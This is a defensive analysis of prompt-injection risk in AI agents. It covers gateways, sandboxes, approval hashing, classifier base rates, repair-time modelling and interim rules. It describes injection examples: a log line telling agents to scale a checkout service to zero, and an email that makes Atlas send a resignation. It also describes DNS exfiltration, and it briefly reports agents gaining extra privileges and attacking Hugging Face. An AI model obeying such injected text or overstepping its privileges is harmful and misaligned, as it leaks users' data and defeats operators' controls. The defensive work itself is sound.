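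Newer designs may protect agents with less loss in the number of tasks they complete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that its agent, with protection always on, solved about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and that turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score. Two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded. The paper also provides machine-checked proofs for the software that enforces the separation, which is about as close as this field has come to meeting Anderson's third criterion. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) instead checks the agent's code with a type system, and reports one successful attack. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another one, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a success for the attacker.

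### Sandboxes and network limits

Rules on tool calls don't help much if the agent writes and runs its own code, because a short script can do what the gateway forbids. The company has to restrict the environment where the script runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives sample settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across many machines. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a single kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host, and Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine.

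The sample sandbox holds no access token, runs with an ordinary user's rights, and can write only to a 512-megabyte scratch folder. Sandboxes normally get no outside connection. The agent itself may connect only to the gateway, one model provider, and the service that looks up internet names (DNS).

Two of those three can leak data. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that anything in the agent's context goes to the model provider by design. The DNS rule in the sample permits lookups of any name, so a hijacked agent could look up a name that begins with a customer's phone number and ends in the attacker's domain, and the query would reach the attacker's name server. Limiting lookups to the few names the agent needs would prevent this.

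Network limits help because serious leaks usually require three things together: text from strangers, access to sensitive data, and a way to send that data out. A support agent has to read text from strangers, but the company can still restrict its database login to one customer's records and its outgoing mail to one address.

### Human approval

The gateway can hold an action for a person to approve when neither a rule nor a model can judge whether it is sensible. Podala Narasimha's design ties each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name and its exact arguments. If the agent gets approval to email one customer and then changes the recipient, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the action. Approvals also expire, so the agent can't save one for later.

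The reviewer sees who made the request, the exact arguments, a preview of the change and the agent's reasons. A hijacked agent may write persuasive reasons. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model-based permission monitor, because it received text that the agent controlled. Reviewers should decide from the arguments and the preview, which the gateway can produce without the agent's help.

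The 0% result from Shi and colleagues assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who rejects every suspicious expansion. A tired employee with sixty requests waiting will do worse, so it matters that only 6% of the updates needed approval.

### One forbidden action, step by step

Podala Narasimha's framework, dated October 2026, combines these mechanisms for agents that operate servers. In one of its walkthroughs, an attacker controls a program on a shop's servers and writes a line in the program's log instructing any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. That would leave no copies of the checkout running.

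1. A quarantined agent reads the log and passes what it found to the planning agent, marked as quoted data. The planner may ignore the instruction.
2. If it doesn't, it calls the scaling tool with the number of copies set to 0. The gateway sends the tool's name, the arguments and the identities involved to a rule engine, where a rule forbids scaling to zero. The gateway refuses the call.
3. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the request reaches the Kubernetes API server, which makes all changes to the cluster. A second rule there also rejects zero. Its failure setting is "Fail", so the server refuses the change if it can't evaluate the rule.
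4. The refusals appear in the logs and raise an alert.

The sample rule in step 3 has a gap because it applies only to requests from accounts in the agents' group. In this design the agents can't reach the API server, so the request comes from a tool server, whose account is in another group. The rule as written would let that request through. An operator who copies the sample would therefore have one fewer barrier than he thinks, unless he corrects it to follow the architecture's list of components, which calls for rules that match both agents and tools.

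Both rules also forbid only a reduction to exactly zero copies, so an agent could reduce the checkout from fifty copies to one, which is nearly as bad on a busy day. In production, the gateway would send that request to a person.

Podala Narasimha presents the framework as a design study, reporting no measured attack success rates and proposing experiments for others to run. The walkthrough therefore shows how the barriers should work but gives no evidence of how often they work.

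### Guardrail classifiers and the base rate

The operator of a guardrail classifier sets the score above which a request is blocked. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. One of the three detectors that Shi and colleagues tested reads the result of each tool call and ends the agent's run if it flags a possible injection. All three did poorly on AgentDojo, with many missed attacks and false alarms. Shi and colleagues suggest that detectors work well mainly on text similar to their training data.

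*CT0* (2026) had more success with one of its two guard models. The test used 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks on each:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded, of 64 | Clean tasks solved, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1 | 4 | 13 |
| S2 | 2 | 22 |

The two guards stopped a similar number of attacks, but the agent finished ten fewer clean tasks with S1 and only one fewer with S2. A third guard, a fixed list of text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks. However, the agent then finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

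Attacks make up a far larger share of benchmarks like this one than of normal traffic. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate requests.

- Correct blocks: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Wrong blocks: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

About 5,095 requests are blocked, and 95 of those blocks, roughly 2%, are correct. At three minutes per block, reviewing them all would take about 255 hours. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%, or one honest request in 10,000.

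Giving the classifier fewer requests to check may be easier. Suppose only 20,000 of the million requests lead to an email or another outside effect, and all 100 attacks are among them. A simple rule can pick out those 20,000. The same classifier then wrongly blocks about 100 requests and still blocks 95 of the attacks.

### Whether probabilistic filters belong in the design

Security engineers disagree about whether a control that is only probably right should count as protection. Podala Narasimha calls such filters "hygiene" and excludes them from the barriers his design relies on, because attackers can look for the cases a filter gets wrong. An attacker who can try many wordings needs only one to get through, and each refusal helps them choose the next. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also points out that such defences offer no formal guarantee.

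Rules can't describe some attacks. For example, an email to the right customer that contains another customer's address passes every check on the recipient. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't handle attacks on an agent's text, or attacks that stay within the powers the task requires. The strict designs also fail many legitimate tasks, and a company that loses half of its agent's usefulness may switch the protection off. S2 lost one task in 23. A model's own resistance to injection is also a probabilistic defence, and on AgentDojo it now accounts for much of the difference between an agent that fails half the time and one that hardly ever fails.

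The objection to filters is convincing when a permission depends on them, but weak when they only add to limits that already hold. The company can test for this dependence by asking whether it would still grant the permission if the filter let everything through. It would not let the support agent's login read every customer's record without the classifier that looks for other customers' data in outgoing emails, so it should narrow the login before it relies on the classifier. Once the login covers only the customer on the ticket, the agent has little of anyone else's data to send, and the classifier can catch what remains, such as a name that a colleague pasted into the wrong ticket.

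## Measuring the time between discovery and repair

A new gateway rule protects the support agent only once it takes effect. The harm the email weakness can do therefore depends on how long the company takes for each step, from the faulty update to the confirmed repair. A single figure for "time to repair" does not show how long most of those steps took.

### Five dates

Suppose the email tool's maintainers add the recipient argument on a Tuesday, and the agent's software fetches the new list of tools on Wednesday. That Wednesday is day 0, because the agent can email strangers from then on. The test the following Monday, day 5, finds the weakness.

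| Date | Where the company can look it up | Email weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness introduced | Log of when the agent fetched the new tool list | Day 0 |
| Weakness found | The finding's record | Day 5 |
| Interim control in force | Gateway's record of its active rules | Day 6 |
| Permanent repair deployed | Release record of the email tool | Day 24 |
| Closure verified | Report of the re-test | Day 26 |

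If the re-test on day 26 passes, it confirms that the exposure window closed on day 24. If it fails, the window is still open.

The date a flaw was introduced is the hardest to establish. For instance, if a model provider changes a model without announcing it, the company's logs won't record the change. The company can still narrow the date to the period between the last test that passed and the first that failed, which is seven days if it tests weekly.

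Measuring from discovery is easier because the ticket system records that date automatically. For the email weakness, this would give 19 days. It would also give 19 days if the company had discovered the weakness on day 50 and repaired it on day 69. A company that measures only from discovery can't tell whether it is finding weaknesses any sooner.

### How many attacks get through

The dates can be turned into an estimate of the number of successful attacks:

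Expected successful attacks = r × [U + (1 − b) × P]

Here r is the number of attempts a day that would succeed if nothing stopped them. U is the number of unprotected days, P is the number of days under the interim control, and b is the share of attempts that the control blocks.

For the email weakness, U is 6 and P is 18. Let r be 0.5, or one attempt every two days. Without the rule, all 24 days are unprotected and the company can expect 12 successful attacks. With a rule that blocks 90% of attempts, it can expect 0.5 × (6 + 0.1 × 18) = 3.9 successful attacks.

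The formula is most useful for comparing improvements. Here are three, with a good rule and a mediocre one:

| Change | U | P | Attacks if b = 90% | Attacks if b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Find the weakness four days earlier and move every later step up by four days | 2 | 18 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Halve the time under the rule | 6 | 9 | 3.45 | 5.25 |
| Add the rule on the day of the finding | 5 | 19 | 3.45 | 7.25 |

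With the good rule, earlier discovery is clearly the better investment, because it removes days on which every attempt succeeds. With the mediocre rule, faster repair is slightly better. The two are equal when the rule blocks about 56% of attempts, so the company needs to know how well its rule works before deciding whether to spend money on testing or repairs.

The last row shows that if the rule blocks 90% of attacks, adding it one day sooner stops as many attacks as cutting nine days from the repair.

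An r of 0.5 makes the sums easy, but it is much higher than the r of about 0.012 in the ranking example, which has seven attempts a month with a 5% chance of success each. With that value, the 3.9 attacks become about 0.09. The order of the options stays the same because r multiplies everything.

That is only true while r is constant, and attackers often learn from each other. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before a patch existed and three more exploited afterwards. If attempts against the support agent doubled after day 6, halving the time under the rule would prevent 0.9 attacks instead of 0.45.

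The formula also counts every successful attack equally. If the first one sends out the whole customer list, the later ones hardly matter, and the company should care about the chance of at least one success. When attempts arrive independently, that chance is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of successful attacks. Reducing x from 3.9 to 1.9 lowers the chance only from 98% to 85%. At the lower rate of attempts, the same improvement roughly halves the chance, from about 9% to 4%. If one success is enough to do the damage, shortening the window by a few days does little against a weakness that people already attack every other day.

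### Why repairs wait

The permanent repair of the email tool takes one engineer 40 hours, or five working days. But it comes 18 days after the interim rule, and much of the extra time is spent waiting for other work to be finished.

If a company receives twelve findings a week and can repair ten, its backlog grows by two a week, or 104 in a year. If arrivals fall to ten a week while the backlog stands at 40, the backlog stays at 40 and a finding waits four weeks on average. This is an application of Little's law, a result from queueing theory:

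average wait = average backlog / repairs per week

As long as the backlog is stable, the law holds whatever order the team works in, but the order determines which findings wait. If the team repairs one urgent finding a week immediately, the other nine wait about 4.4 weeks each.

A growing backlog delays the lowest-ranked findings most. Suppose the team repairs the top ten of each week's twelve findings within the week and never repairs the other two. The median time to repair, calculated from closed findings, is then under a week, even though one finding in six stays open permanently. A better measure is the share of findings still open after, say, 28 days, because it includes those that nobody has repaired.

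Backlogs have forced some organisations to refuse new reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, and HackerOne's IBB as examples. Refusing reports keeps the queue short, but the weaknesses remain, and the people who could repair them may no longer hear about them.

### Faghani's model of faster discovery

AI tools that search for weaknesses could make these queues longer. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this by giving each system a hidden pool of weaknesses. Assessors find some share of the pool in each period, while new code and changed settings refill it. AI multiplies the rate of discovery by a factor k. The backlog is stable over the long run if

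average arrivals that need repair < average repair capacity

New weaknesses keep refilling the pool, which greatly affects what happens after a company buys a better scanner. Suppose the company's systems contain 120 hidden weaknesses, staff introduce six more each week, and assessors find 5% of the pool each week, which is also six. Every weakness they find needs repair, and the company can repair ten a week. A new tool doubles the rate of discovery to 10%, so k is 2.

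In the first week the tool finds 12 weaknesses, more than the company can repair. But the pool shrinks, and after about four weeks the tool finds fewer than ten a week. The backlog grows by only four or five findings before it starts to fall. Eventually the tool finds six a week again, the rate at which staff create new weaknesses. By then the pool has fallen to 60, and the average weakness stays hidden for ten weeks instead of twenty.

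If staff introduced 12 weaknesses a week, there would be no such recovery, because the tool would keep finding about 12 a week. The company would have to repair more or introduce fewer. A company whose queue grows after it buys a scanner should therefore find out whether the growth is temporary or permanent before it hires anyone.

Faghani also models the effect of overload on ranking. When more findings arrive than the staff can assess, dangerous ones get stuck behind minor ones, and the model increases the exposure to reflect this. For a single weakness, before that adjustment, the exposed time is

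Ω = max(0, T − δ / m)

where T is the time from discovery to repair, δ is the time from discovery to a reliable attack, and m is the factor by which AI speeds up the attackers' work. If a repair takes 19 days and an attack normally takes ten days to develop, the weakness is exposed for nine days. If AI makes the attackers five times faster, it is exposed for 17.

This formula suits a software flaw that a researcher discovers before any attacker does, but it suits the email weakness less well. An attacker needs only a cleverly worded ticket, so δ is about zero and the formula gives 19 days. The weakness was reachable for 24 days, because it existed for five days before anybody found it. Setting δ to −5 would add those days when m is 1, but when m is 5 the formula would give 20 days, wrongly implying that faster attackers reduce exposure. To include attacks before discovery, the model would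 have to measure time from when the weakness appears.

Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems, in which an attacker who compromises one can move on to others. A backlog makes a system easier to compromise, and segmentation, which restricts connections between systems, makes it harder for an attacker to spread. One set of runs used a network with a few heavily connected hubs and discovery at eight times the normal rate. In the results below, risk is the extent of compromise weighted by each system's importance, so lower is better.

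| Measure | Doubled repair capacity | Connections weakened by 60% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 0.330 | 0.883 | 0.343 |
| Risk | 0.657 | 0.828 | 0.623 |

Doubling repair capacity gave a risk of 0.657, compared with 0.828 for segmentation, a gap far larger than the margins of error of about 0.01. Adding segmentation to the doubled capacity lowered the risk only slightly further. These results suggest the opposite of the claim in the paper's abstract that segmentation can reduce the spread of compromise in such networks more effectively than faster repair alone.

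Doubling repair capacity also reduced the table's LCC figure, apparently the size of the largest compromised group, more than segmentation did. It fell from 0.838 to 0.587 with doubled capacity and only to 0.790 with segmentation. Repair therefore seems to do better even if the abstract is about spread rather than total risk.

Neither result shows which of the two a real company should buy. Doubling the repair staff may cost far more than restricting some connections, and the simulation's parameters don't come from any company's records. The settings are also harsh, since attackers controlled a fifth of the network, measured by importance, within about two and a half of the 70 time steps in all three scenarios. Faghani presents the results as a qualitative check on the model's behaviour and suggests estimating repair capacity from a company's own history of closed tickets. A company can check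 the stability condition without a simulation, using two numbers from its ticket system.

### What repair records show

The best field data concern conventional software. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median time to fully repair a flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%.

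Organisations had partly repaired most of the other 74%. Zafran's *Patches take weeks, exploits take hours*, a security vendor's account of the same data, puts the share with no repair at all at 16%, up from 12%. That leaves 58% partly repaired, presumably because organisations patched some of the affected machines and not others.

The number of these flaws that the median organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The data cover more than 13,000 organisations.

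Qualys, a security company, supplied over a billion repair records for Verizon's analysis. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes for Qualys that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. This figure and Verizon's 43 days probably measure different things. Abbasi's seems to describe individual cases, each being one flaw on one machine, while Verizon's describes the time until a flaw is fully patched. A company may patch half of its affected machines within nine days and reach the last one in the seventh week.

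The steady nine-day figure also hid a growing backlog, much as in the example of the two findings that nobody repairs. In the latest year, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. The number of cases still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million over four years.

However, the total number of cases rose even faster, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Dividing open cases by total cases gives about 45% still open after four weeks in the first year, so the organisations still repair a larger share on time than they did then. Some of the growth may also come from Qualys scanning more machines.

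Organisations that try to repair flaws before CISA adds them to its catalogue have the same trouble. They repaired 63.7 million cases early, 30% more than the previous year, but the share repaired early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi concludes that no gradual increase in staff, tools or process will close the gap, and recommends automated repair. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although its figures support the point about volume.

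A good interim rule greatly reduces the harm from a slow repair. If the company repaired the email weakness 43 days after discovery, on day 48, it could expect 24 successful attacks without an interim rule and 5.1 with one that blocks 90% of attacks.

Patching may be the wrong comparison, though, because no vendor will release a patch for the email tool's permissions. Verizon's figures for cloud accounts at third parties (outside suppliers of services and software) are a closer comparison. It took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings about weak passwords and misconfigured permissions, but only a month to resolve half of those about missing or weak multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. If the company took 240 days to repair the email tool, it could expect 14.7 successful attacks even with the 90% rule, more than the 12 it could expect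 with no rule and a repair on day 24.

A company could repair an agent's permissions faster than a supplier's cloud account because it controls the permissions itself, but the repair could also be slower if several teams have to agree. The company should therefore record the five dates for its own findings and use published figures only until it has enough of its own data.

The data also come from 2025 and predate the latest frontier models, as Verizon acknowledges in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). If those models find flaws faster, this year's queues may be longer.

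### Attacks that come before the repair is possible

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures how soon attackers exploit a flaw relative to the release of its patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that exploitation began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. Help Net Security reports that the average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

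Attackers never exploit most flaws, so a time to exploit of one week before the patch does not describe the typical flaw. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes an earlier Mandiant analysis of 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and that attackers did exploit. Of these, 97 (70%) were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a patch was available.

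A few extreme cases can also change a mean greatly. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the mean time from patch to exploitation would be minus seven days, even though nine of the ten patches came first. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives widely differing means and medians for a different measure, the time until a flaw enters CISA's catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 to 28.5.

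The 70% figure suggests that a few outliers alone don't explain the negative mean. The three flaws that attackers used most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were also zero-days. Even a customer who installs every patch on the day of its release is too late to stop the first attacks on flaws like these.

Mandiant counts from the patch's release, and a vendor may know about a flaw for weeks before releasing a patch. Its figure of minus seven days therefore doesn't measure how long attackers have before defenders discover the flaw. For the support agent, that gap is five days. At half an attempt a day, 2.5 of the 3.9 successful attacks expected with the good rule happen before discovery. Automated repair can't prevent these, because nobody knows about the flaw yet. Even if the company added a perfect rule and repaired the tool within a minute of Monday's test, it would still expect 2.5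 successful attacks.

Finding the weakness sooner would help, and so would a standing limit, meaning a restriction that applies whether or not anyone knows of a weakness. For example, a gateway rule that rejects unlisted arguments would have stopped the new recipient field on day 0.

Less precise limits are useful too. Suppose a standing restriction stops half of all attacks on the agent, and the interim rule still blocks 90% of those that get past it. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 3.9 to 1.95, almost the same gain as finding the weakness four days earlier. Other limits, such as the narrower database login, reduce the damage from attacks in those first five days rather than the number of attacks.

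Specialists in conventional security have reached similar conclusions. Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, says in IT Brew's *By the numbers* that "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore", given the volume of flaws. He recommends defences that limit what attackers can reach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) still recommends rapid patching, along with strictly isolating the internet-facing servers that attackers often target and giving each account as few permissions as possible. The two recommendations are compatible, since faster patching protects against attackers who arrive late, like the three groups that exploited SharePoint after its patch.

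Standing limits can block legitimate work every day, including the many days when there is no weakness to exploit, a problem that interim controls mostly avoid. Standing limits are therefore best suited to powers that an agent hardly ever needs, such as the support agent's power to email strangers. A permanent ban on refunds above $50 would be much harder to justify if customers are owed such refunds every day.

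## Containing a known weakness until it is repaired

The company finds the email weakness on day 5 and repairs it on day 24. In between, it has to decide how much of the support agent's work to give up so that the agent can't send customer data to strangers.

### How much function to give up

The table lists interim controls roughly in order of how much function they remove.

| Interim control | For the support agent | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
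|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the specific action | No emails to addresses outside the customer database | Takes an hour to add, and customers hardly notice | Covers only what it describes |
| Human approval | A person releases each email | Works where no rule can describe a bad email | Slow, and tired reviewers approve too much |
| Narrower credentials | The database login reads only the customer on the ticket | Limits the loss from attacks nobody has thought of | Breaks tasks that need wider access |
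| Disabled tool | The agent drafts answers and staff send them | Leaves no email rule to get wrong | Loses the tool's legitimate uses too |
| Isolated agent | The agent runs with no connection to live systems | Assessors can study it safely | Customers get no answers from it |
| Suspended system | Nobody runs the agent | Works before anyone knows the cause | All of its work stops |

The order can change with the details. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per email, approving all 2,000 daily emails would take almost 17 hours, so human approval might cost the company more than a narrower login. Approval is more practical for the handful of emails that a rule would otherwise refuse.

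Narrowing an agent's credentials is an underused interim control. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) lists over-broad access tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through an agent's connections to cloud services. Narrowing credentials may take longer than adding a rule, but the company will probably want to keep the narrower credentials after the repair.

The company can also accept the risk, which leaves both the system's functions and the danger unchanged. This is reasonable when every available control would cost more than the harm it would prevent, or when some danger remains after a control is applied. In the ranking example, a manager could accept the $3,000 a month that remained under the gateway rule, but only until a set date, when the manager would have to decide again.

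A narrow control works only if somebody understands the weakness well enough to describe it. If customer data is leaking and nobody knows how, the company should suspend the agent and replace the suspension with a narrower control once it knows more. The engineer on duty therefore needs permission to disable a tool or stop an agent at night without first finding a manager.

### Virtual patching

Web security teams have long used narrow rules as interim controls, a practice called virtual patching. A firewall in front of a web application blocks requests that would exploit a known flaw, while the flaw stays in the application's code. Teams do this when the vendor hasn't released a patch, when they need time to test one, or when the application is so old that they are afraid to change it.

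Suppose an online shop passes whatever a visitor types in the "order number" field straight to its database, including database commands. A virtual patch could refuse requests that contain particular commands, but an attacker may find a spelling that gets past it. If the patch instead accepts only eight digits, the attacker can't write a command. This patch is also easier to check, because its author only has to know what a valid order number looks like.

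The method also works for AI agents when the dangerous part of a tool call has a form that a rule can describe, such as an address, an amount of money or a file path. It works poorly on the text of a ticket, because valid complaints have no fixed form. For the email weakness, the company should therefore apply its rule to the recipient.

### The email rule from finding to removal

The procedure has eight steps:

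1. Confirm the cause and list the agents it affects.
2. Choose a control and give it an owner, a review date and a condition for removal.
3. Run past traffic and the saved attacks through it.
4. Run it in observation, where it only logs what it would block, unless waiting would cost more than its mistakes.
5. Enforce it and review what it blocks.
6. Repair the weakness itself.
7. Re-test the repair with the control switched off.
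8. Remove the control.

On Monday, day 5, the email tool's maintainers confirm that it accepts any recipient. The updated tool won't send anything without one, so the gateway can't simply refuse calls that include a recipient. The gateway also has no connection to the ticket system, and building one would take days. It can look up customers' addresses, though, so the gateway team writes this rule:

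```
WHEN the support agent calls the email tool:
    IF the customer database does not answer:
        HOLD the email and alert the rule's owner
    ELSE IF every recipient exactly matches a customer's address:
        ALLOW the email
    ELSE:
        BLOCK the email and log the ticket number and recipients
```

The rule checks every recipient because the field may accept a list, and an attacker could add his own address after a customer's. It requires an exact match because searching for a customer's address anywhere in the field would also accept a longer address that begins with it.

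The team records which finding the rule addresses, who owns the rule, when to review it, and that they can remove it once a re-test passes with the rule turned off. The review date should trigger a reminder and leave the rule running. If the rule switched itself off on day 20 and the repair arrived on day 24, the agent could email strangers again for four days.

The support agent has sent about 10,000 emails since the update, and an engineer checks their recipients against the rule. Suppose it would have blocked ten. Six went to addresses that differed from the customer's record only in capitalization, so the engineer changes the rule to ignore case. Two went to a courier about lost parcels. They did no harm, but the agent's mandate is to answer the customer on the ticket, so blocking them is correct. The last two went to customers who had changed their address that morning, and the gateway's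 copy of the database had not yet been updated. The corrected rule would wrongly block only these two, or one email every two and a half days.

Somebody should also read the ten emails. If one of them sent customer records to a stranger, the company would have an incident as well as a weakness to deal with. The engineer then tries the assessor's test ticket and several variations, including a list with one customer and one stranger, and checks that the rule blocks them all.

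The company should skip the several days of observation that would normally come next and have the rule start blocking on day 6. In the ranking example, the rule prevented an expected loss of $27,000 a month, or $900 a day, so five days of observation would cost $4,500. Two wrong blocks in those five days would cost $40, at perhaps $20 each for staff to send the emails by hand. Even if live traffic produced a hundred times as many wrong blocks as the replay, they would cost $4,000.

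The answer is different for a second possible control, a limit of one customer's records per ticket. With the recipient rule in place, only about $100 a day of expected loss remains, so the limit can't save more than that. If it wrongly refused 1% of 2,000 lookups a day, 20 customers a day would have to wait for a person to help them, at a cost of $400. A few days of observation might show that most wrong refusals involve business customers with several accounts. The team could then adjust the limit for these customers before enforcing it.

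On day 24 the maintainers release the permanent repair. When the support agent calls the tool, it now compares the recipient with the customer on the ticket and rejects any other recipient. Other departments can still write to suppliers under their own permissions.

After the repair, the assessor repeats the test on a copy of the agent with the gateway rule switched off. If the rule were on, it would block the test email even if the repair did nothing, and the company would then remove its only working protection. The assessor also tries to send one customer's data to another customer, which the gateway rule never prevented. The tool itself must block both attempts.

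After the re-test passes on day 26, the team can put the rule back in log-only mode for a week. If the log shows an email that the rule would have blocked and the mail server shows that the email was sent, the repair is incomplete. Otherwise the team deletes the rule and any exceptions to it. The company may prefer to keep the rule as a second barrier, but should then move it to the standing rules, state its new purpose and assign someone to maintain it.

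### How interim rules go wrong

The easiest mistake is to write a rule that fits only the attack in the report. A rule that blocks the mailbox the assessor used, or a phrase from the test ticket, will pass a test that repeats the same attack but fail against almost any other. A change to a network can be too narrow in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI blocked a known route its agents had used to gain extra privileges, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

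Wrong blocks lose emails, and if they happen often, somebody may bypass the gateway entirely by connecting the agent directly to the mail server or running a script on a laptop. It helps to give staff a quick way to report a wrong block, and to have one named person who can correct the rule the same day.

Some interim rules stay in place after the reason for them is gone. Suppose that two years later the company lets customers name a relative to receive answers on their behalf. The old recipient rule blocks these emails, and the engineer who investigates finds a rule that nobody remembers. Deleting it may reopen a weakness that somebody left unrepaired because the rule was there, while adding an exception makes the rule harder to understand. A company that adds two interim rules a month and removes one will have 24 more after two years, and each makes the effect of the next harder to predict.

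A rule that works well also makes it tempting to postpone the repair. To prevent this, the company could let the rule's owner extend the review date once, after which only the manager who would otherwise have to accept the risk could extend it. The company could also send the assessor's test email through the rule every week to check that the rule still works.

### Letting an agent impose the control

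The company needed a day to put its rule in place. An AI model that reads the logs could react much faster, but an attacker can write some of what appears in those logs, and the model may be wrong even without an attack.

*PocketAgents* addresses this by separating the investigation from the decision to act. Each investigating agent consists of three files: a manifest that lists the actions it may request and the fields its report must contain, a prompt that describes how to investigate, and a context file that holds local facts such as which services normally exchange data. The agent can only read the logs, and it can make only a set number of queries. The system blocks nothing until ordinary code has checked that the agent's final report has the right format and requests an action listed in the manifest.

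*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports 18 trials of an imitation ransomware attack on a small simulated network. In 13 of them, the agent's report passed the checks and the system blocked the attacker's connection, which left one infected machine and no stolen files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt to the model. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

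Four of the five failures came from the format check. In three, the agent wrote an analysis in prose and no report. In the fourth, it produced eight reports along the way but included none in its final answer, and the system ignored the earlier ones because the agent might have revised its conclusion since. In the fifth failure, the agent submitted a valid report that didn't confirm an attack. GPT-5.2 stopped the attack in all six of its trials, while GPT-4o-mini stopped it in only two of six.

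The format check keeps a malformed report from changing the network, but it also makes the response fail open, meaning that the attacker's traffic continues when the system rejects a report. Barbieri and colleagues had planned 36 runs, and in the other 18 the model's provider rejected the request before the investigation began, for reasons such as outdated model names. Leaving those runs out of a comparison between models is fair, but a company with the same faulty settings would have had no response. Such a system needs a fallback, such as holding the support agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes and calling a person if no valid report arrives.

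A third check, applied only after the trials, was whether the report's target appeared in the logs the agent had read. All 13 blocks passed. Even if run live, this check wouldn't stop every mistake, because an attacker who can put a false accusation in the logs can also put an honest customer's address there. The manifest then limits the damage, since an agent that can only request a hold on emails to one address can't shut down the whole service.

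Every trial contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the system blocks something wrongly. The system also can't yet set a block to expire, so somebody has to remember to remove each one. Barbieri and colleagues started timing after an alarm had gone off, so their 26 to 76 seconds cover only part of what Dehghantanha calls the time to contain an attack. The design is promising for blocks that staff can easily reverse, but there isn't enough evidence yet to let it suspend a service that customers depend on.

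### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it finds and repairs weaknesses in the agent in its Atlas browser, a process it calls a rapid response loop. The agent reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf.

The loop starts with a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. This attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would react and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and resubmit the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

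In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email during that task and sent the resignation instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI trains an updated version of the agent's model against it. OpenAI had already released one such version to all Atlas users by the time of the post. It also uses the records of successful attacks to change the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. If attackers use a new technique in the wild, OpenAI can imitate it and run it through the same loop.

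The post gives no measured times for any of this, so "rapid" could mean two days or two months between the discovery of an attack and the release of the new model. It also doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, or how many harmless requests the new model refuses. OpenAI later published a low failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, but that was a different test and doesn't supply the missing figures for Atlas.

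OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully "solved". A retrained model may resist the resignation email but follow a new version of it, and in that respect the repair resembles an interim control. Consistent with this, OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites the task doesn't need, which narrows the agent's credentials, and to read its requests for confirmation carefully, which is a form of human approval.

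### How far to trust an automated repair

If AI agents could also write the permanent repair, interim controls might be needed for only an hour or two. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do so, using 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each of 11 agents received the program's code, an input that made the program crash, and the tools to build and run it.

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. To count as solved, the patched program also had to handle related inputs that crashed the unpatched program, produce the same output as a correctly repaired version on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of tasks and solved 59.2%. Raising its budget from $5 to $15 per task increased the share solved only to 61.5%, and raising it again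 to $25 brought no further improvement.

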